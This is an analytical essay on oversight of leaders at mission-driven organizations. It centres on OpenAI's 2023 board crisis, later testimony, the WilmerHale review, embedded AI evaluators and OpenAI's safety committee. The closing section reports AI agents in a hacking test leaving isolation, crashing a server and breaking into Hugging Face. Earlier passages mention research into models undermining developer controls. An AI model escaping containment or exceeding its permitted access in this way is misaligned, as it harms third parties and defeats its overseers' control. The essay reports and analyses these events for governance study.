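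Magnum accuses Mittal of this kind of failure. In a court filing in September 2026, it alleged that she had been abusive, had put friends on the board ahead of independent candidates, and had steered about $350,000 from the Foundation to a nonprofit she founded. Her lawyers called the filing an attempt at intimidation and said that Unilever executives had earlier dismissed the same allegations as slander. She is suing for defamation. Whoever is right, the owner is a poor judge of the allegations because it had wanted her gone for other reasons. The merger agreement provided no neutral body to investigate her.

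It also matters whether the owner shares the mission. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that Cohen and Greenfield were discussing a buyout that would give ordinary employees stock (KSL, *Ben & Jerry's explores deal with KKR executive to separate ice cream brand*). Employees might care more about the company's campaigns than Magnum's shareholders do. But their wages and savings would both be tied to the company, so they might hesitate over a campaign that put both at risk.

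## What happened when OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive?

Unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who could not overrule the company's owner, OpenAI's directors had no owner above them. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. Much of the public evidence about the directors' reasons for dismissing him comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor.

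### Six directors and a 52-page memo

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a better-than-human form of AI, benefits all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board remained the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities", as OpenAI (2023) said when it announced the dismissal. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no vote on the board, and the independent directors held no equity. One of them, Tasha McCauley, later testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra.

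By November 2023 the board had six members. Three were co-founders: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center. The independent directors had only half the votes, so if Brockman sided with Altman, they needed Sutskever for a majority.

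Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had waited until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He then described his concerns to the independent directors, who asked for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

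Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had already complained to Altman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document in which Murati wrote that constant panic was causing chaos and that Altman undermined her by taking his concerns to other people.

The independent directors had their own reasons to distrust Altman. In trial testimony reported by Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner said she learned about the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, from screenshots on Twitter. She said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Shivon Zilis, a former director, also recalled that the board had been extremely concerned about the lack of communication before the release. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children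 with him, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

### Five days in November

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day they announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. They gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company that day.

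Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, but many began campaigning for Altman's return. McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would collapse without Altman, and that its collapse would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying, in effect, that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission.

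Over the same weekend, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders. Under the proposal, Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembers the other directors being much more supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

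Murati soon stopped siding with the board. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about how he might return. The board replaced her that Sunday with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. He soon threatened to resign as well unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Microsoft began working on a backup plan within about a day of the dismissal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees to work under Altman. More than 750 of the roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. They wrote that the board's handling of the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company". Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Many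 employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Late on 21 November the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at that point. Altman also accepted an outside review of the events, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out.

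Altman had made the old board's departure a condition of his return. At the trial, Musk's lawyer showed texts from that weekend in which Altman, Nadella and Taylor discussed who should sit on the new board. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports Altman's answer that he had needed these reassurances, and that the old board itself had appointed the new members and rehired him. The old board did formally make those decisions, but Altman still had a say in who would oversee him, just after the board had dismissed him for a lack of candor.

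### Testimony and a verdict about timing

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, after OpenAI had restructured again. Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial on the board's dismissal of Altman, hoping to show that he was dishonest.

In a recorded deposition, a lawyer asked Murati whether by autumn 2023 she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest with her. After a very long pause she answered, "Not always", according to a reporter's courtroom notes in Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026). She also testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had approved skipping a safety procedure for a new model. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and during the crisis she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. The Standard's *In OpenAI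 trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes her fear of "the company completely blowing up".

Toner testified that the board acted because of a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than any single event. McCauley described repeated crises and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. She had also heard that others at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty.

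Altman disputed this account. He told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings (*Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony*, 2026). He would not accept that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Under questioning, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

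Hardly any of these witnesses were neutral. Altman was defending his job, and Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had lost them their board seats. Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies. Sutskever's interests were more mixed, because he still held a stake in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman is somewhat more credible because it could have reduced the value of that stake.

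On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The verdict therefore neither cleared Altman of deceiving the board nor showed that he had done so. Even a ruling on the merits might have left the question open, because Musk's claims were about a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury also saw only part of the evidence, because in March the judge had barred OpenAI from telling jurors that a prominent law firm had independently investigated the dismissal, and had barred Musk from using testimony that quoted a Wall Street Journal account of it. The main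 reasons, given in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), were that the newspaper account was hearsay and that the law firm's work would have needed a "mini-trial".

### A rushed case that few people saw

Sutskever gave some of the strongest evidence that the board prepared badly. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. His memo contained claims he had heard only from Murati. One was that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, which Murati had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Another was that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Sutskever did not check the first claim with Lightcap or the second with Brockman, and said it had not occurred to him to do so.

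The gap also affected the accusation closest to OpenAI's mission. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on sending a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to an internal safety board, but Sutskever did not ask the colleague. At his deposition, he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, and he realized he had never known whether Altman wanted it to. The memo suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he could not recall any discussion of interviewing them. He now thinks second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

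The directors may have done more checking than Sutskever knew about, and their own dealings with Altman gave them evidence that didn't depend on Murati. They also had a reason to hurry, because Altman could have lobbied directors or tried to change the board if he had learned of the discussions. In October Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea, after she published an article that praised Anthropic and criticized OpenAI. Without Toner, the vote against Altman would have been three to two, and he would have kept his job if one director had changed their mind.

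The board's secrecy before the vote doesn't explain why it stayed silent afterwards. According to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*, Nadella testified that he never received "a specific answer" about why the board had acted, and he called the attempt "amateur city". Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a vague accusation from directors many had probably never met. Shear, whom the directors had chosen, also wanted evidence.

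The main problem with this explanation is Murati's behavior. She knew the evidence better than almost anyone, since she had supplied much of it. She texted Altman that the directors had explained their reasons to her, and in the same exchange she hoped that Nadella could reverse the decision. Hearing a fuller explanation did not win her over. Toner blamed Murati for not telling her team that she had helped cause the dismissal. According to Field, Toner said that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and had not understood "that she was the wind".

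The chief technology officer's silence may still have mattered a great deal. If she had told employees that Altman had misled her, some of them might have hesitated before signing. The directors appointed her without making sure she would defend their decision, and she told them she did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" it.

### Staff who could leave together

OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman, and nobody could legally remove the directors. The staff letter and Microsoft's offer did not change that, so the directors could have stayed in office and let people resign.

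The directors could not keep the employees, and OpenAI was worth little to its mission without them. Threatening to quit is usually risky, because each employee has to find another job and can't be sure that colleagues will follow. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk, because employees could keep the same colleagues and boss and have the computing power they needed. The offer and the employees' letter threatening to quit also strengthened each other. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Nadella testified he had been "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", yet his offer made it much easier for them to go.

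The directors were then in a poor position even to serve their own mission. If they refused to resign, Altman and most of the staff might carry on the same work inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had supported Altman's return for this reason, because she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety. Sutskever said he signed the letter for a similar reason, to keep the company from being destroyed.

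If their accounts are accurate, Campbell and Sutskever were acting out of commitment to the mission. That complicates Packer's idea that devoted members will challenge a leader who harms the group, because the same commitment can lead members to oppose the leader or support him. Sutskever challenged Altman in the way Packer describes, then helped bring him back for the sake of the same group. The executives and Toner also disagreed about whether the mission required OpenAI to survive.

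Many employees presumably had financial motives as well. Anyone who expected to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation had a reason to want a quick settlement. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity, but he can speak only for himself. Employees may also have felt social pressure, since their colleagues were declaring support in public and anyone who did not sign would have been in a very small minority. The number of signatures shows how weak the board's position was, but it is much poorer evidence of what the signers thought about Altman's honesty.

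### Whether the directors were wrong

The board could have been mistaken about the facts, or right about the facts and wrong to think that they justified dismissal.

Several people who had worked closely with Altman said under oath that he was not always truthful. But Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and Toner and McCauley had heard from both of them, so the four witnesses were not fully independent sources. Some of the conduct can also be read more charitably. In his memo, Sutskever cited as one example of lying that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would run. Altman may have been deceiving them, or he may have disliked confrontation and told each of them what they wanted to hear. Either way, a board has much the same problem if it can't rely on what its chief executive tells it.

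It is harder to say whether dismissal was the right response. Murati described her complaints as "completely management related" and thought Altman should stay. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a nonprofit board should not accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000, and he assumed its version of the facts was true. Even so, his standard is reasonable. Directors don't have to prove fraud to replace a chief executive, and the board had claimed only that it had lost confidence in Altman because he was not candid.

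When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no. The regrets he expressed in the deposition were about the method. On the evidence now public, the directors had good grounds for distrusting Altman but had not investigated enough to know how much of the memo was true. Investors have since valued OpenAI at $852 billion, but this success does not show that the directors were wrong, because their duty was to the mission and a high valuation is weak evidence of whether the company is fulfilling it.

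Even if the board was wrong, that would not explain why it lost, because the people who forced the reversal had not examined the evidence and found it false. Most employees had never seen it, and Nadella said nobody had given him a specific reason. A board with an excellent case might have lost the same way if it had kept the case to itself.

### Where the sequence broke

OpenAI's board got further than most of the boards in the earlier cases in the sequence of noticing, hearing, investigating and acting. Senior people noticed a problem, the directors heard about it, and they voted to remove Altman. They failed at the last step because they could not make the dismissal last, mainly because of the power of the staff and Microsoft. The thin investigation and vague announcement made this worse by leaving the directors with little to show anyone who doubted them.

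The second step had worked slowly, and the delay made it harder for the board to act. Murati wrote down her complaints in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the board had investigated them then, it would have faced a much less famous chief executive and employees with less money at stake. By the time Sutskever's memo arrived, ChatGPT had made Altman one of the best-known people in the industry. But Sutskever thought the earlier board was too friendly with Altman to remove him, which gave him a reason to wait. A complaint in 2022 might have reached the directors without leading them to act.

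## Who should investigate a leader, and who should see the findings?

OpenAI's old directors dismissed Altman after very little investigation. After he returned, the new board ordered a fuller investigation, which took the law firm WilmerHale three months. OpenAI published a summary of a few hundred words. The inquiries into RZIM, the Southern Baptists and John Smyth's abuse all led to much more detailed reports. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, but those evaluators mostly study AI models, and finding that a model is safe doesn't show whether executives are honest with the board.

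### WilmerHale's review of OpenAI

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the board's two new directors, interviewed several law firms and picked two WilmerHale lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). A special board committee chaired by Taylor and Summers retained the firm on 8 December 2023. Altman did not choose the investigators and could not dismiss them.

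The weakness was that Taylor and Summers, who oversaw WilmerHale's investigation, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. They had played no part in his dismissal, so they were not judging their own decision, but Altman had discussed the new board's membership while that deal was being made. If WilmerHale had found that he deceived the old board, Taylor and Summers would have had to consider dismissing him again, only a few months after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* reports that Microsoft, which had offered those employees jobs, now had a nonvoting observer on the board.

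WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, their advisers and OpenAI's executives. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board. The firm also found that the directors had not acted because they were worried about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. It concluded that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It faulted them for acting quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Testifying under oath, Sutskever later said much the same about the process.

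The special committee endorsed the decision to rehire Altman, and he regained his seat on the board. Yet the summary left out the main dispute, which was whether Altman had misled the board, as the old directors claimed. According to the summary, OpenAI's statements to several groups had not been the problem, but the board was not among the groups listed. WilmerHale also found that the directors' November announcement, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, had accurately described their reasons. The review therefore confirmed that the directors believed the accusation, but OpenAI did not publish a finding on whether they were right. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

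The finding about product safety is also hard to interpret. Sutskever, in his memo, and Murati, in later testimony, both accused Altman of dishonesty about safety checks on new models. The directors may have cared about these episodes as signs of dishonesty rather than danger, though an outsider can't tell without the evidence. If so, WilmerHale's finding is accurate but much less reassuring than it sounds.

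Even OpenAI's directors may have little to consult, because the investigation produced no written report, according to a New Yorker finding relayed by Tech Brew. The committee said WilmerHale had briefed it several times. If WilmerHale gave its findings only orally, the public summary is the clients' account of what their lawyers told them, and later directors have to rely on colleagues' memories. One of those colleagues, Summers, left the board in November 2025.

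### The terms of four inquiries

Legal privilege is the right to keep communications with one's lawyers secret. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a company's privilege can cover what employees tell its lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege belongs to the company, so only the company can waive it, even if an employee wants the interview made public. An organization that hires a law firm to investigate its leader can therefore keep much of the result secret, even from people who sue it.

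| Inquiry | Who commissioned it | Was that body under scrutiny? | Legal privilege | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale on OpenAI (2024) | A special committee of the new board | Not over the dismissal, but its chairs had joined in the deal that restored Altman | OpenAI announced no waiver | The committee's summary |
| Miller & Martin on RZIM (2021) | RZIM's board | Yes, it had known of an accusation since 2017 | RZIM released the firm's report; any wider waiver is unclear | The firm's report |
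| Guidepost Solutions on the Southern Baptists (2022) | A task force set up after a vote by the messengers | No, the inquiry was into the Executive Committee | The Executive Committee waived it | A full report, quoting emails and legal advice |
| Makin on John Smyth (2024) | The Church of England | Yes, up to the archbishop of Canterbury | Some legal advice disclosed, including the Titus Trust's | A full report |

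The Southern Baptists came closest to an inquiry that its subject could not control. The messengers wanted the Executive Committee to waive attorney-client privilege. Its trustees argued for weeks, and opponents feared that a waiver would expose the Convention to lawsuits and endanger its insurance. In October 2021 the trustees voted 44 to 31 to waive it.

Without the waiver, Guidepost could probably still have shown that staff received reports of abuse and did little about them, but it would have had much more trouble showing why. Some of its most important evidence was legal advice, such as the lawyer's warning not to ask for details of reported abuse. When lawyers help decide how an organization treats complaints, their advice is part of the conduct under investigation, and privilege can keep investigators from seeing the most useful evidence.

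RZIM and the Church of England both commissioned inquiries into matters in which they were implicated, and both published damaging reports. Welby resigned within days of the Makin review's publication. So an organization that chooses its own investigator doesn't always get a mild report, but it can still narrow what is investigated. Miller & Martin's report covered what Zacharias had done far more than what his directors had known, and the theologian Adrian Thatcher complained that the Makin review's terms excluded the beliefs of Smyth's circle.

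Confidentiality agreements can also keep evidence from an investigator. OpenAI's announcement contains nothing about releasing witnesses from them. In the RZIM case, Lori Anne Thompson and her husband had signed one with Zacharias himself, so the ministry could not cancel it on its own. Miller & Martin did not have enough data to assess their case fully, though the agreement may not have been the only reason. It is unclear whether any witness needed a release in the Southern Baptist or Smyth inquiries. An organization that wants a thorough investigation can tell everyone at the start that it will not enforce such agreements against people who speak to the investigators.

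### The case for keeping findings secret

Organizations can have legitimate reasons for not publishing an investigation's findings. Witnesses may hold back if they expect their words to become public, particularly if the person they describe still decides who gets promoted. A detailed report can also help people who want to sue, and it can ruin someone's reputation over accusations that no court has tested.

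The published inquiries give some evidence that people will speak candidly even when the findings are made public. Many trustees spoke to Guidepost, and victims gave Miller & Martin and Makin very painful accounts. But the reports don't show how many people stayed away because they feared publication. Investigators can protect witnesses by leaving out their names, though this works less well among a company's top executives. A reader at OpenAI could have guessed who was in a particular meeting or who had taken a particular screenshot. The need for candor can justify withholding interview notes, and sometimes whole episodes, but it is a weak reason to withhold the answer to the main question, which in OpenAI's case was whether Altman had misled the board.

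The fear of lawsuits was realistic. Musk had filed his first suit against OpenAI eight days before the summary came out, and any finding against Altman would have helped him. After Guidepost's report, a former president of the Southern Baptist Convention sued the Convention and the firm for defamation. A judge dismissed most of his claims in 2025, but by then the defendants had been in court for two years.

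But secrecy didn't protect OpenAI for long. Privilege covers what people tell the lawyers, but not the events themselves, so Musk's lawyers could question Sutskever, Murati and Toner about them under oath. The public learned the details from a competitor's lawsuit, where the competitor's lawyers chose many of the questions. OpenAI couldn't use the review to respond because the judge had kept it from the jury.

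Fairness to the accused mostly requires a chance to answer before publication. Makin's report includes the denials of people it criticizes, and Welby has continued to dispute some of its findings. Withholding findings can also be unfair, since neither Altman nor the former directors can point to a published finding on whether he was honest with the board. When Toner and McCauley criticized OpenAI in The Economist in 2024, Taylor and Summers cited WilmerHale's review against them, and readers could not check what it had found on the disputed point. An organization that wants to keep a review confidential out of fairness should not then cite it in an argument.

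An organization can also choose something between full publication and a bare summary. The Charity Commission suggested a reading room or numbered copies when Save the Children's chair withheld a report from most of his trustees. Every director who may have to vote on a leader's future should at least be able to read the investigators' written findings. The public needs less detail, but it should learn the inquiry's terms, the conclusion on each main accusation and the leader's reply. A mission-driven organization has a particular reason to publish that much, because it asks donors, members or the public to trust it with a purpose they can't easily check.

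Full reports can take years. The Makin review began in 2019 and was published in 2024. An AI lab could release several generations of models in that time, so its board may have to publish brief findings first and a fuller account later.

### Outside evaluators at AI labs

Outside researchers have tested AI models for years, usually shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI systems, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It wants "embedded" evaluators who work inside a company with the same access as its employees.

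Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman soon followed. On 12 September he called it "a great idea" to give evaluators "employee-like access" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts on them.

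This is close to ordinary internal audit, applied to AI models, and sending the reports to directors is sensible. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Commerce Department has its own testing center, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence.

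Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with independence, because each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled system for funding such work.

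METR published its first results under the new access on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where redactions mattered, so readers know far more about what is missing from this report than from OpenAI's account of the WilmerHale review.

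METR also read the private version of a risk report Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was technically defensible but gave readers a less worrying picture than its private analysis did.

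OpenAI's program is narrower. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company released principles for assessors in late September, which included time for it to fix problems before publication. Two days after signing the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator. Then, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

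Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks. Transluce's staff can examine several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning and selected safety tests. OpenAI approves the evaluators and decides on their requests for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will disclose which requests the company refused.

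Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the program plausibly satisfies the accord but does not meet Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). That seems right, because Altman endorsed the access an employee has, and employees don't need the company's approval to have a substantive conversation with a colleague.

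### Why testing models does not test executives

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is to find out whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. These questions are important, but they don't cover what the chief executive tells the board.

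Suppose a chief executive assures directors that a new model has passed an internal safety review. An evaluator with the right records could discover that it hadn't. The directors would then know that the statement was false, but not whether the executive had lied, misunderstood, or repeated a subordinate's mistake. To settle that, someone would need the executive's messages, the board's minutes, and private interviews with those present. The board would also have to grant this access itself, since an executive under investigation should not be able to limit it.

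Evaluators could still help with the first part. A board normally learns about the company's models from the executives who build them, and an outside report lets it check their account. METR made a similar check when it read Anthropic's two risk reports, although it was testing the company's candor with the public. Under Transluce's agreement, the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board that can require safety measures and halt model releases. If an executive has told the committee something different, its members can see the discrepancy.

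Anthropic has described a broader role, in which evaluators speak directly to employees, follow decisions about models and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Such an evaluator might well hear that an executive had misled the board. OpenAI's current terms make this less likely. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee with a complaint about a senior executive would have good reason to stay quiet. Transluce can take its own concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, but the committee would have to decide whether to investigate.

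## What powers do the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic have, and are they enough?

Outside evaluators can report problems to an AI lab's overseers, but only the overseers can make the lab change course. At OpenAI, they are the directors of a nonprofit, whose Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a model. At Anthropic, they are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in the company and can select a majority of its directors. Both groups have stronger formal powers than most of the overseers in the earlier cases. However, OpenAI's old board also had strong formal powers, and its dismissal of Altman lasted only five days.

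### Which features of a board make a difference?

There are too few AI labs to compare those with strong boards to those with weak ones, but there are plenty of charities. Since 2008, American charities have had to disclose any significant theft, embezzlement or other unauthorized use of their assets in an annual tax filing. Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2017), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, collected 764 of these disclosures from 682 charities for 2008 to 2012. They paired each one with a charity of similar size, in the same field and year, that had disclosed no loss, and tested whether 11 features of governance predicted which charities had lost money.

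Each of the 11 features, tested alone, was associated with fewer losses after adjustments for factors such as a charity's age and growth. When the researchers tested features together, the most consistent results were for an outside audit, a board that received the tax filing before the charity submitted it, a written conflict-of-interest policy, and managers employed by the charity rather than a contractor. Oversight by lenders, government funders or donors who attached conditions to their gifts was also associated with fewer losses.

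The results for independent directors were less certain. A higher share of them predicted fewer losses when considered alone, but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.118) once the researchers also accounted for conflict-of-interest policies and for family or business ties among insiders. This suggests that what a board regularly reviews may matter as much as who sits on it, though it doesn't show that independent directors are useless.

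The study can't establish that audits prevent theft, because careful charities may both hire auditors and lose less money for other reasons. The charities also reported their own policies, and may not have followed all of them. But well-governed charities probably detect more of the theft that occurs, so the study may understate how much good governance helps. More importantly, theft leaves traces in the accounts, whereas a decision to train or release a dangerous model may leave none. The finding about routine scrutiny seems most likely to apply to AI labs, because a board can't act on a problem it doesn't know about.

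### What California got from OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit kept control. After OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), the state agreed not to object.

Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of stock. The board can also remove directors, although the memorandum does not state that only the board can do so. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create other shares that vote on directors.

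OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. This is stricter than Delaware's usual balancing test for public benefit corporations. If delaying a risky model by a month would cost $1 billion in sales, the directors would have to ignore that loss.

That rule could be hard to enforce, because directors who were thinking about money can always give a reason based on the mission. OpenAI also hasn't published its definition of a safety and security issue, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public". The pace of training, for example, could count as a safety issue or a commercial one.

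The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and the company must give it a contractual right of approval over actions relating to safety and security. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if a model passes the tests in OpenAI's safety framework. That framework is the published policy on which dangers the lab tests for and what it will do if a model poses them. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all of its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

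The directors of Ben & Jerry's had significant powers, but a judge would not let them sue to protect those powers. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in this respect, because the California Attorney General can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The nonprofit must also give the state at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its own shares. The state can hire experts to review such a deal at the nonprofit's expense.

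But the notice period doesn't give the attorney general a veto, and the office still depends largely on what OpenAI chooses to disclose, as the Charity Commission did with Oxfam. Senior people from the company are to be available to the office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's committees twice a year. The office can ask questions at these meetings, but it has to know what to ask about.

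### A power over releases and a breach before release

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee has used its authority. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay." The committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter also said that nobody at the company had pushed back.

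This is better evidence than anything in the memorandum, since it describes something the committee did. Still, the public doesn't know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. The second is more worrying, because the committee will matter most when a delay is expensive.

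The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 tested a different part of the committee's job. OpenAI's AI agents, which should have been working in isolation, had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity with a test of the models' hacking abilities, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later, and the agents then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

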